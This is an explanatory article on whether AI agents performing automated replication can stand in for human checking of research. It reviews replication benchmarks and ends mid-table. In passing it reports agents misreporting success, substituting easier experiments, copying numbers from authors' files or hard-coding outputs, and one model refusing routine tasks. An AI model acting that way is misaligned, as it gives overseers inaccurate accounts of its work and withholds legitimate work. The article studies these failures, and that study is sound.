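# Automated replication as a substitute for human verification of research claims

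## What replication checks and what it would replace

Replication means repeating a study to see whether the reported result comes out again. A published number can be wrong for reasons readers cannot see in the paper, such as a copying mistake or a software bug, and repeating the work is the most direct way to find out. Until recently only people did this, and they did it rarely because repeating one study can take weeks. AI agents (language models that write and run code and complete long tasks by themselves) can now do much of the work, and some researchers and conference organisers have started to use them for it. If this automated replication works well enough, people might no longer need to check research themselves. Whether that follows depends on what replication can detect and how much checking people actually do.

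### Four ways to repeat a study

Researchers have no settled vocabulary here. The economists Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, keep "reproducibility" for tests on the original data and "replicability" for tests on new data, and divide the two into five types. Machine-learning researchers often use a grid with four boxes, which appears in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. That grid files rewritten code under "robust", whereas the economists give it a type of its own. Four plainer terms cover most of the ground:

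- Re-execution is running the original authors' code on the original data. Both come from the replication package, the code and data that authors release with a paper.
- Reimplementation is writing the code afresh from the paper's description and running it on the original data or on public data.
- New-data replication is repeating the study's method on data that the original did not use.
- A robustness check is repeating the analysis with other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion holds.

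(The economists' fifth type, conceptual replicability, tests the same hypothesis with a different design on new data. In practice that is a new study.)

Suppose a team publishes a new way of training a language model and reports that it raises accuracy on a 500-question test from 75% to 79%, or from 375 right answers to 395. The 79% could be wrong in at least four ways.

The 79% in the table could be a typo for the 76% that the team's program printed. Re-execution would reveal this at once. Reimplementation would also reveal a discrepancy, but a replicator (the agent or person repeating the study) who gets 76% from new code cannot easily tell whether the paper has a typo or the new code has a mistake.

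It could be a bug: perhaps the scoring script counts empty answers as correct, and the new training method makes the model leave more answers empty. Re-execution prints 79%, as published, because it runs the same faulty script. Someone who writes a new scorer from the paper's description has no reason to count empty answers as correct, and gets something nearer 75%. Real cases are often subtler. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) lists several from machine learning: training that draws on the test data, difficult samples dropped from the test, and a "best" version of the model picked from several training attempts.

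The invented 4-point gain could be luck. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.75 × 0.25/500 + 0.79 × 0.21/500), or about 2.7 percentage points. The gain is 1.5 times that, and a training method with no effect would show a gain at least this large about one time in fifteen. Re-execution and reimplementation on the same 500 questions can't expose this kind of luck; only fresh questions can. Chance also enters training through the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of the same configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model, with only the seed changed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, almost twice the invented gain, and the researchers had to discard five conclusions they had already written down.

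The result may also depend on a fragile choice. For example, the gain may appear with the learning rate the team picked but vanish with two others that were just as reasonable. A robustness check tests for this, and results fail it often enough to matter. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who re-analyse published studies, tested 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. Brodeur (2026), in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, reports that over 85% of the claims were reproduced from the original materials. When the teams varied the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. When they changed how the study measured its outcome, 45% did, though this was based on only 96 estimates.

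| Mistake behind the 79% | Re-execution | Reimplementation | New-data replication | Robustness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in the table | Exposes it | Shows a gap, cause unclear | Shows a gap at most, since new data differ anyway | Exposes it if the original setting is among those run |
| Bug in the scoring script | Repeats it | Exposes it, unless the new code has the same bug | Exposes it only with a new script | Usually repeats it |
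| Lucky set of questions | Repeats it | Repeats it on the same questions | Exposes it | Mostly misses it |
| Fragile choice | Repeats it | May expose it by accident, if the paper omits the choice | May expose it, if the choice suited the old questions | Exposes it |

Re-execution is usually the easiest of the four, and on its own it reliably catches only the typo. The table also has no row for an unsuitable test. If the 500 questions are a poor measure of the ability the paper claims to improve, the claim can be wrong even if all four repetitions produce 79%.

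### Human verification in practice

Human verification means people checking a research claim, including its question, design, code, data and interpretation. Few papers receive all of these checks.

Nearly every paper gets peer review, in which a few researchers read the manuscript and advise an editor, normally without running anything. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, measured how many errors reviewers find. They planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each test paper and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, and training barely helped. The reviewers took just under two hours per manuscript, going by the figures for the BMJ trial in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A careful reader could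 find the planted errors in the text, but would not see from the text that a scorer counts blanks as correct.

Checking is probably even weaker in machine learning. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) points out that conference reviewers work to short deadlines and cannot replicate experiments, so the venues trust the reported numbers by default. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, several of the largest conferences tell reviewers that they may read submitted code but don't have to. They also found that only 40% to 50% of accepted papers at five top venues come with public code, and that the share fell in 2025. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to one of those venues, ICLR, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues also ran a checker built on the language model GPT-5 over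 2,500 published papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, mostly minor. People reviewed 316 of the flags and confirmed 263.

Some computer science conferences add artifact evaluation, in which volunteers test whether the authors' code runs. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) notes that authors can decline it, that most venues do it after acceptance, and that the common badges certify only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. The paper also cites a survey of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at top security conferences. About 40% had artifacts and 44% of those ran, so roughly 18% of the papers had working code available.

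Economics has gone furthest in making re-execution routine. The American Economic Association's data editor's office checks where the data came from, whether data and code are available, and whether the code regenerates the tables and figures, according to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Data Editor* page. The office handles about 400 articles a year and has written 4,470 reports on some 2,791 manuscripts, by the AEA Data Editor's own count. Undergraduates do almost all of the checks after about 20 hours of training. This part of human verification looks easiest to hand to an agent, since it follows a protocol and requires little judgement about the science. The office may also need the help, because the association is likely to cut its funding.

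Reproduction teams check papers more deeply, and the clearest recent picture of what they find comes from a project that the Institute for Replication ran with *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarises the results. Sixty-seven teams followed one protocol and wrote reports on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of the eligible ones. When the teams started from the authors' final dataset, 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible and 9.0% were not reproducible at all. When they started from the raw data, those figures were 28.4% and 37.3%.

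Researchers turn raw data into a final dataset by cleaning the data, excluding participants and constructing variables, and they share those steps much less often. Raw data and cleaning scripts were fully available for 46.3% of the articles. Part of the drop therefore reflects missing files rather than wrong results, but a reader cannot tell these cases apart. "The result reproduced" can also mean two different things, depending on whether the re-run began with the raw data or the final dataset. The invented study has the same ambiguity, because a replicator could re-score the model's saved answers in minutes or train the model again from the start.

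Besides checking the numbers, the teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. In 40.5% of those, or roughly a quarter of all the articles, at least one problem could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. Fifty of the 67 reports concerned articles with a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers had filed a plan in advance. Forty-two of these departed from the plan, and 17 of the 42 disclosed none of their departures. Someone has to compare the plan with the paper to find such departures, because re-running the code would not show them.

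A larger study also found that papers reproduced less often when less of the original material was available. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, drew 600 papers from 62 journals and could get the authors' data for 24.3% of them. Where they had data and code, 75.0% of the papers they tested reproduced precisely. The rate was 43.2% with data alone and 11.0% where they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources.

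This work does not scale. Teams in the institute's project on economics and political science spent an average of 13 active days on each paper. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) observe that such efforts have taken hundreds of trained researchers to assess a negligible fraction of published research.

The remaining checkers are rival groups, who check a result because they doubt it or because it competes with theirs. Their checks can be severe. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested recent training methods under one standard evaluation and found that reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant gain when applied to models already trained on a stronger model's outputs. But nobody assigns rivals to papers, and machine learning has had few regular places to publish what they find. *Position* (2025)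 argues for a conference track devoted to refutations and critiques, and cites a prize-winning 2022 paper on data privacy among those that other researchers have publicly contested. In 2026 NeurIPS took a step in that direction with its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, which makes reproducibility studies an official track and includes AI tools for replication in its scope.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

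People who propose automated replication as a substitute for this patchwork can mean three different things, and the evidence each would need is different.

The strong meaning is replacement. An editor, a funder or a company accepts the agent's verdict, and no person examines the claim.

In a weaker sense of substitution, agents filter the work by checking everything, and people look only at what the agents flag. At the 2026 conference STAI-X, an agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers before publication, and human reviewers sent 20 of the problems it flagged to the authors. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks required no action by the authors, while three of the 48 successful ones did require action. A run can fail because data is restricted or an experiment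 is too long for the conference's computing budget, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the paper. Filtering can also miss errors in the papers that agents don't flag, because nobody looks at them again.

The third meaning is addition, where agents check claims that nobody would otherwise have checked. The AI company Hugging Face and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv organised one such effort. Hugging Face's guide *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructs agents to reproduce the major claims of papers from that year's ICML, another large machine-learning conference, with the goal of covering every accepted paper. Most of these claims would otherwise not be checked at all, so even a mediocre check can be worth having, but it can also do harm. Dong and colleagues recount one case in which the organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper was wrong after they noticed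 that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units.

### The argument for full replacement

Addition needs little defence and filtering needs some. Replacement needs a real argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Agents can do the replication. Given the paper and whatever its authors released, they arrive at a result of their own often enough to be useful.
2. The verdict separates right results from wrong ones. Two things would spoil it: false matches, where the replicator agrees with a reported result that is wrong, and false failures, where it does not obtain a reported result that is right.
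3. The replicator does not share the original's errors. If the agent's new scorer also counts blanks as correct, it will confirm the 79%.
4. The replicator reports what it found, not what was expected. An agent that has the figure 79% in front of it could adjust its code until 79% comes out.
5. A re-run covers what people would check, including whether those 500 questions were a sensible test in the first place.
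6. It is affordable. Re-scoring saved answers costs next to nothing, but training a large model a second time may not.

If all six hold, people can stop checking the claims that agents have checked.

Premises 3 and 4 are conditions for premise 2, since a shared error and a biased report both produce false matches. They are still worth separating because the two problems have different remedies. A different model or a fresh implementation might help with shared errors, and hiding the published result might help with biased reports. Premise 5 is independent of these, because it could be false even if an agent repeated every study flawlessly.

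The premises can also hold in some cases and not in others. Re-running an economics paper's regressions, for example, may easily satisfy premise 6 but barely satisfy premise 5. The weaker kinds of substitution also depend less on the premises. Addition needs only premises 1 and 6, and enough of premise 2 to keep false accusations rare. Filtering needs premise 2 mainly to ensure that the agent doesn't pass many wrong results, since people will catch its false alarms.

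All six should be compared with human checking as it is now done, which is far from perfect. An agent that misses half the errors in a paper might still do better than a reviewer who spends two hours on it and finds fewer than three in nine. This makes the case for automated replication easier to make than it first appears. The standard also varies by venue, because trained students already re-run the analysis for articles in American Economic Association journals, while no one does this for a typical conference paper. Counting who finds more errors is only a fair comparison if agents and humans are looking for the same ones. The planted error that the BMJ reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Re-running that trial's analysis code would have reproduced the published numbers without revealing the flaw.

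## How AI agents reproduce a paper and how often they succeed

Premise 1 is that agents can do the replication. Researchers mostly test this with benchmarks, in which they run several agents on a fixed set of papers and count the successes. Published success rates range from under 10% to over 90%, and much of that spread depends on how much of the study the agent has to rebuild.

### One attempt, step by step

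In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they picked one number in advance, from the experiment that needs the least compute but still supports the main claim, and set a GPU budget and a rule for what counts as a match. One of the papers presents SharpZO, a way of adapting CLIP (a widely used model that matches images with text) to a new task. SharpZO searches for better prompts by trial, running the model only forwards, whereas researchers usually adapt a model by sending error signals backwards through it. The number to reproduce is an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes, after tuning on 16 labelled examples per class.

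The agent starts by reading the material it is given: the paper's source text, the supplementary files, links to the released code and data, and the target result, a test accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT. Salunkhe and colleagues withhold the settings that produced this result, so the agent has to work out from the paper which version of CLIP the original authors used, how many examples they tuned on, and what values they gave the method's own parameters.

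Next the agent has to choose the experiment that produced the number it is trying to reproduce. An accuracy measured with another version of CLIP would correspond to a different row of the paper's tables. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B made this kind of mistake on TTPL, a route-planning method. The target of 3.25% was for a version with one option switched off, but the released script treated the typed word "False" as true, so the option stayed on. The agent noticed the bug, but one step later wrote that it was running the right version, and it reported success with 2.86%, which matches a different row.

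The agent then installs the software. Its isolated environment lacks even PyTorch, the library that most machine-learning code needs, and some packages have no ready-made version for its processors. Errors at this stage are easy to miss. When an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 installed the code for Toto, a forecasting model, the installer replaced the GPU version of PyTorch with one that runs only on ordinary processors. The only sign was one line among dozens in the log. The agent discovered the problem when it checked whether PyTorch could detect a GPU, and it reinstalled the right version. Its final error score was 0.6166, compared with 0.617 in the paper.

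SharpZO's code is public, so the agent may only have to run it, though released code can need repair. The code for LayerNorm Scaling, a method for training language models, converted the method's name to lower case and then checked for it in capitals, so the method never switched on. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the bug by comparing the code with a copy in the paper's supplement. It changed two lines and confirmed that the model's output now differed from the ordinary version's before using any GPU time on training.

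The agent runs the experiment on a GPU, and all the time it holds the GPU counts toward its budget, including time spent working out what to do next. SharpZO reports a run time of 12.7 minutes on one A100, which Salunkhe and colleagues convert to 0.07 hours on the faster H100. The smallest budget in the benchmark is 8 H100-hours, over a hundred times as much, so an agent has time for many failed tries.

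Finally, the agent compares its number with the paper's and writes a report. Unless the paper gives its own tolerance, a result matches if it is within 5% of the reported value, which for SharpZO means between about 75.4% and 83.4%. An LLM judge, a language model that grades replication attempts (here Claude Sonnet 5), then traces the number back to the command that produced it and scores the attempt from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as reproduced. The judge is needed because the agents' own verdicts are unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the judge confirmed 73 in total. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82, where 1 would mean both marked exactly the same runs as reproduced.

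An attempt can pass under this rule while reproducing little of a method's claimed advantage. In the LayerNorm Scaling run, the agent's model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 24.93, well within the tolerance around the paper's 25.76. The agent also trained the ordinary version, which reached 25.07, compared with 26.73 in the paper. The method's advantage was therefore 0.14 instead of 0.97. The judge noted the smaller gap, attributed it to the single training run, and graded the attempt as reproduced.

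### Running the authors' code

Agents do best at re-execution, and have improved at it quickly. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, covers papers in computer science, social science and medicine whose released code is known to work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) note that the best agent solved 19% of its hardest tasks when the benchmark was released, and that a later evaluation reached 51.1% with Claude Opus 4.1. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have since effectively saturated the benchmark, meaning they score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish good agents from better ones.

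Alizadeh and colleagues built a newer test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, with 221 tasks drawn from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In 211 of the tasks, the agent has to regenerate a result from the paper's original data and code. In the other ten, the materials are insufficient and the correct answer is to report that they are. They ran each agent three times and averaged the scores.

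| Agent | Tasks right | Papers with every task right | Tasks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

The code in these packages was rarely ready to run. Authors had left out the names of software packages it needed, or written in file paths that existed only on their computers. Claude Code fixed these problems every time. Codex often could not, even though the testers gave it extra instructions for building a working script. These failures explain only part of Codex's lower score, because it was right on only 75.5% of the tasks it answered.

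Claude Code's high scores are unlikely to come from having memorised the papers. It was right on 93.3% of tasks from papers published before its training data ended and 96.2% of tasks from later papers. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to identify the anonymised studies from their files, it got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1% of them.

For someone checking papers, the whole-paper column matters more than the task column. Alizadeh and colleagues included a result only if they had got it identically in three manual runs, so nearly every wrong answer is the agent's error. Even the better agent got at least one result wrong in about one in five papers.

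Complete materials don't guarantee this kind of success in machine learning. Salunkhe and colleagues confirmed that 34 of their 100 papers came with code, data and trained models, and the best agent reproduced 14 of them, or 41%. These runs needed GPUs and more fragile software, and they used different models, so we can't attribute the gap between 41% and 93% to the field alone. Salunkhe and colleagues also checked only that the materials existed, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues first reproduced the papers themselves.

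### Rebuilding what the authors did not release

RECLAIM mainly measures how missing materials affect reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into three tiers by what the authors had released, and ran each of four models once on every paper. "Weights" in the table below are the numbers that make up a trained model. Without them, the agent has to train the model before testing it. Without code, it has to reimplement the method.

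| Model | Code, data and weights released (34 papers) | No weights (33 papers) | No code (33 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |

With one run per paper, these rates are rough. Fourteen successes in 34 papers are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 58%. Missing code is clearly a bigger obstacle than missing weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 41% to 12% without code is too large to be chance, but its fall from 41% to 27% without weights could be, and the other three models did no worse without weights.

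Papers without code are overrepresented in the table. Among the NeurIPS papers that Salunkhe and colleagues could fully classify, 33% belonged in the first tier, 44% in the second and 13% in the third. Weighting the results by those shares would put DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall rate at about 30%. This estimate covers only experiments that fit within 96 H100-hours, because the benchmark excludes larger ones.

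Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so none of the four models they tested was among the strongest available. The rates therefore probably understate what the best agents of late 2026 could do on the same papers.

A language model also read each run and assigned it one main outcome.

| Main outcome | Runs (of 400) |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, result outside the tolerance | 76 |
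| Reproduced | 72 |
| Wrote the method anew and never checked it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment from the target | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or test split | 38 |
| Stopped before producing any number | 31 |
| Spent most of the run on installation problems | 24 |
| Never started the experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number found in the authors' files instead of its own | 9 |
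| No label | 28 |

(One run that the judge graded as reproduced carries the label for measuring the wrong thing, hence 72 here and 73 above.)

In the largest group of the 76 misses, the agent did what a careful person would do but got a different number from the paper's. Nobody has reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of the misses come from the agent, from chance in training or from an error in the paper.

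The most common outright mistake was implementing a method without testing it. Papers usually report a baseline next to the new method, and a replicator can reproduce the baseline first to check the code. On one paper with a baseline of 61.4%, an agent's version of the baseline reached 54.21%. The agent displayed both figures, kept building on its version, and reached 40.82% against a target of 65.9%. The two stronger models made this kind of mistake 20 times and the two weaker ones 43 times, which suggests that it will become rarer as models improve. But the stronger pair measured the wrong model or dataset slightly more often than the weaker pair, 21 times compared with 17.

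When agents ran a different experiment, they often did so for convenience. One agent had to reproduce a result for a specific method of finding circuits in language models (the parts of a network that carry out a given task). Before writing any code, it chose another method from the same paper because that one was "the cleanest to implement", and it never measured the method it was supposed to test.

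More computing time would not have made most of these attempts succeed, since failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average. In the 48 attempts with the largest budget, 96 H100-hours each, the agents used 6.2% of it, and one attempt succeeded. An agent working on SemCoT, a method for shortening a model's reasoning, measured 39% accuracy, while the paper reports about 46%. It considered another run that would have taken 2.1 of its remaining 31 hours, but decided against it and honestly reported the shortfall. A person who wanted to know whether the paper was right would probably have kept going.

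RECLAIM compares different papers in each tier, and papers without code may also be harder in other ways. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues) avoids that problem by varying how much code the agent gets for the same paper. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, removes key functions from a working codebase. The agent has to write those functions from the paper's description, run the experiment and obtain the reported results. Success falls rapidly as more functions are removed, so missing code by itself makes the task much harder. Agents that could run and debug their code could outperform those that followed a fixed procedure. Agents also succeeded far more often with five tries than with one, but extra tries only help a replicator who can recognise which one is right.

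### Rebuilding social-science analyses from their descriptions

Agents are more successful at reimplementing papers in economics and political science, where they usually have to write a statistical analysis rather than a training program. Kohler and colleagues took 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible. They used a language model to extract a description of the methods from each paper and to blank out the numbers in its results tables. The agent got the description, the empty tables and the data, and had to write code to fill in the tables. It never saw the paper, its results or the original code.

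The three best agents produced coefficients with the same sign as the original 85% to 91% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best agent was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model use files and tools. Over 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original coefficients. These percentages exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to, so counting the missing ones as failures lowers the 80% to roughly 70%.

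Agreement on whole papers was lower. Kohler and colleagues graded every number by its distance from the original, giving an A for a deviation of up to 2% and a B for up to 20%, and averaged the grades for each paper. No agent earned an A on more than about a fifth of the papers, or a B or better on more than 63%. An agent can therefore get most of the signs right and still fail to reproduce a paper's tables.

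The agents' results also varied between runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of them three times on 20 papers, the grades for whole tables were mostly stable, but in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between individual coefficients, the two values differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors. Results also depended on the program used to run the model. GPT-5.4 got 91% of signs right in OpenCode and 75% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler program. In OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as any other agent, many of them to read files.

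To find out why reproductions failed, Kohler and colleagues had another language model trace each discrepancy to its source. It attributed the largest share to papers that described their methods incompletely or in a way that contradicted the code. One paper did not explain how its data recorded party membership, so the agents had to guess. Claude Code assumed that the code 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. The agents' own mistakes were the second-largest source overall but accounted for a fairly small share of the strongest agents' discrepancies.

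That ranking is only indicative, because people who reviewed 49 of the model's labels confirmed 33 and were unsure about ten more. Its direction is still plausible, since the original code reproduced these results and the agents had the original data. The omitted details also limit what better models can achieve. A stronger agent may guess them correctly more often, but it can't recover them from a paper that leaves them out.

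### From PaperBench to PaperBenchX

The best-known early test of reimplementation in machine learning was *PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025. Agents had to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the authors' code. The original authors helped break each paper down into small requirements, more than 8,300 in total according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, and an LLM judge graded each requirement separately. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned an average of 21.0% of the credit, according to Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* page. This score includes partial credit, so it is not the percentage of papers the agent replicated.

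Researchers with machine-learning PhDs tried a subset of the papers, with 48 hours for each. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the researchers scored 41%, while the best agent scored 27% under comparable conditions.

PaperBench now mainly shows how well agents performed in early 2025. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a harder test from a different team, covers fields outside machine learning, such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, materials science and robotics. The team published results in October 2026 for ten agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

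Each of the 93 tasks centres on one claim from a published paper. The agent gets the paper, a specification of what to deliver, and the simulation software that specialists in the field use. The time limit ranges from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7. When the agent finishes, the testers delete its output, rerun its code in a clean environment, and grade only what the rerun produces. The typical task has 38 criteria, which cover the model of the physical system, the running of the simulation, and the evidence that the result supports the claim. An expert had already completed every task in the same environment, so all of them can be done.

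GPT-6 Astra did best, earning 59% of the credit on average and fully reproducing 13 of the 93 papers (14%). A paper counts as fully reproduced if the agent earns more than 90% of the credit. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 58% on average and fully reproduced 12 papers, with help from another Claude model that took over the roughly one in eight tasks Fable refused. For 71 of the 93 papers, no agent achieved a full reproduction.

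The ten agents scored lowest, on average, on the last step, which was showing that the result supported the claim. They averaged 43% on it, compared with 63% for building the model and 62% for running it. In one task on a device that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for validating the result. Simulations can run without errors and still produce plausible numbers for the wrong physical system, for instance because the agent made a mistake when extracting the result. Poor validation is a serious weakness in a replicator because that step determines whether the paper was right.

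The 14% comes from a strict measure, though, because an agent can obtain the paper's headline number and still score below 90% if it did not record that its simulation had converged (settled on a stable answer). Average scores also vary widely by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

PaperBenchX also gives some idea of how much better stronger models might have done on RECLAIM. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a slightly newer version of RECLAIM's best model, earned 45% of the credit on PaperBenchX and fully reproduced 7 papers, while GPT-6 Astra earned 59% and fully reproduced 13. If the difference is similar in machine learning, the best agents would do clearly better than the rates in RECLAIM but would still fail on most papers without code. This is a guess, because the two benchmarks involve very different work.

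### Training a model to replicate

The agents discussed so far all run general-purpose models. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically for replication. They first built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science. Each task removes one results figure from a paper, and the agent must reproduce it by running the experiment. The agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of a GPU, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

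An LLM judge scores each attempt on how closely the figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment implements the method, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent behaved honestly. Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to high scores. Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. It plans the work and hands the coding to Codex, which uses the much larger GPT-5.5.

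Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks like those in its training, and on 60% of tasks from AI-for-science papers that it had not trained on. On the AI-for-science tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone. Falck and colleagues also gave the untrained Qwen3.6-27B the same access to Codex, and Faraday did better, so the gain came at least partly from training and not only from putting a second model in charge.

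Part of Faraday's advantage could come from learning what the judge rewards, because it trained on scores from the same kind of judge that later graded it. Falck and colleagues checked this by asking 20 people with or working towards PhDs to rank attempts. These experts also preferred Faraday's attempts where the judge had found an advantage. In the attempts that Falck and colleagues examined, Faraday was more likely to implement the mechanism behind a claim, while the other agents sometimes hard-coded the output. Replication therefore seems to be a skill that training can improve separately from coding ability. But a good score on Replica reflects a sensible small-scale experiment, which is weaker evidence about a paper than obtaining its reported number at full scale.

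### Why the success rates differ so much

Differences between the models explain some of the spread in success rates, which range from 6% to 93%, but much of it comes from how the tests were designed.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested agents only on results they could regenerate by hand, and Kohler and colleagues only on papers that other researchers had already reproduced. This selection is right for measuring an agent's ability, because a failure then points to the agent or the description rather than to a broken package. But the 93.4% rate applies only to selected papers, not to every social-science submission an editor might send an agent. Miske and colleagues could not get the authors' data for most of the papers they sampled, and no agent can re-execute an analysis without data.

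The tests also differ in how much the agent has to infer. Code specifies every detail of an analysis, including details the authors forgot to mention, whereas a written description leaves some of them open. This is probably the main reason the same kind of agent can do so well on SocSci-Repro-Bench but much worse on the whole papers in Kohler and colleagues' study, although the two tests also use different grading methods.

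The same result can count as a success or a failure, depending on the grading rule. If a replicator gets 76% accuracy where the invented paper reports 79%, the difference is 3.8% of the reported value. Salunkhe and colleagues would count that as a match, while Kohler and colleagues would give it a B. If the 79% was a typo for 76%, then under RECLAIM's rule the correct number would count as a reproduction of the misprint. In PaperBenchX, an agent that earns 89% of the credit on every task would average 89% but have a full-reproduction rate of zero.

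Premise 1 also needs a comparison with people, and here the evidence is thin. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one sustained human effort, in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code, compared with 15% for the best agent on RECLAIM's papers without code. Raff worked on different papers, under different rules and without a fixed GPU budget like RECLAIM's, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

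Premise 1 therefore largely holds for re-executing a complete social-science package, where the better agent was right about 93% of the time and could make repairs that usually take a person an afternoon. It is partly true for rebuilding a statistical analysis. For machine-learning papers without code and for specialist simulations, the tested agents usually failed to reach the reported result. An organiser who only wants to add checks that nobody would otherwise do can accept these failures, provided that a failed attempt doesn't count against the paper. An editor could not stop using human checkers, because most papers of these last two kinds would come back without a usable answer.

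## What a matching or failing result proves

Premise 2 is that an agent's verdict separates right results from wrong ones. Here, a result is "right" if the reported number follows from the method the paper describes, even if that method is a poor test or the number supports a false theory. A high success rate can't establish the premise, because an agent that matched every paper would match the wrong ones too. The premise depends on how much more often the agent matches right results than wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, uses that difference to calculate how much a verdict should change our confidence in a result.

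### How far one verdict should move a reader

The calculation needs three inputs:

- *p*, the prior: the chance that the reported result is right, before anyone repeats the study.
- *s*: the chance that the replicator matches the result if it is right.
- *f*, the false-match rate: the chance that the replicator matches the result if it is wrong.

Suppose a result has probability *p* of being right before replication, and a replication matches a right result with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*. After a match, the probability that the result is right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). After a failure, it is *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

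Suppose that 70% of papers are right, and that the agent matches 41% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. (The best agent in RECLAIM reproduced 41% of papers when the authors had released everything.) Out of 1,000 papers, the agent matches 287 of the 700 right ones and 15 of the 300 wrong ones. A match therefore raises the probability that a paper is right from 70% to 95% (287/302). The agent fails to match the other 413 right papers and 285 wrong ones, so a failure lowers the probability only to 59% (413/698).

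Now suppose the agent matches 93% of right results, about what Claude Code managed on social-science packages. A match raises the probability that a paper is right to 0.98, hardly more than with the weaker agent. But a failure lowers it to 0.15, because only 49 of the 334 papers that fail are right. The stronger agent is better mainly because its failures are stronger evidence that a paper is wrong.

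These inputs are illustrative. Neither RECLAIM nor the social-science benchmark was built around results known to be wrong, so neither provides a false-match rate. RECLAIM's 41% match rate also comes from papers that nobody has shown to be right. If 30% of them were wrong, the agent would have matched about 56% of the right ones.

The false-match rate matters as much as the success rate. The table keeps the prior at 0.70 and varies the other two inputs.

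| Right results matched | Wrong results matched | Belief after a match | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
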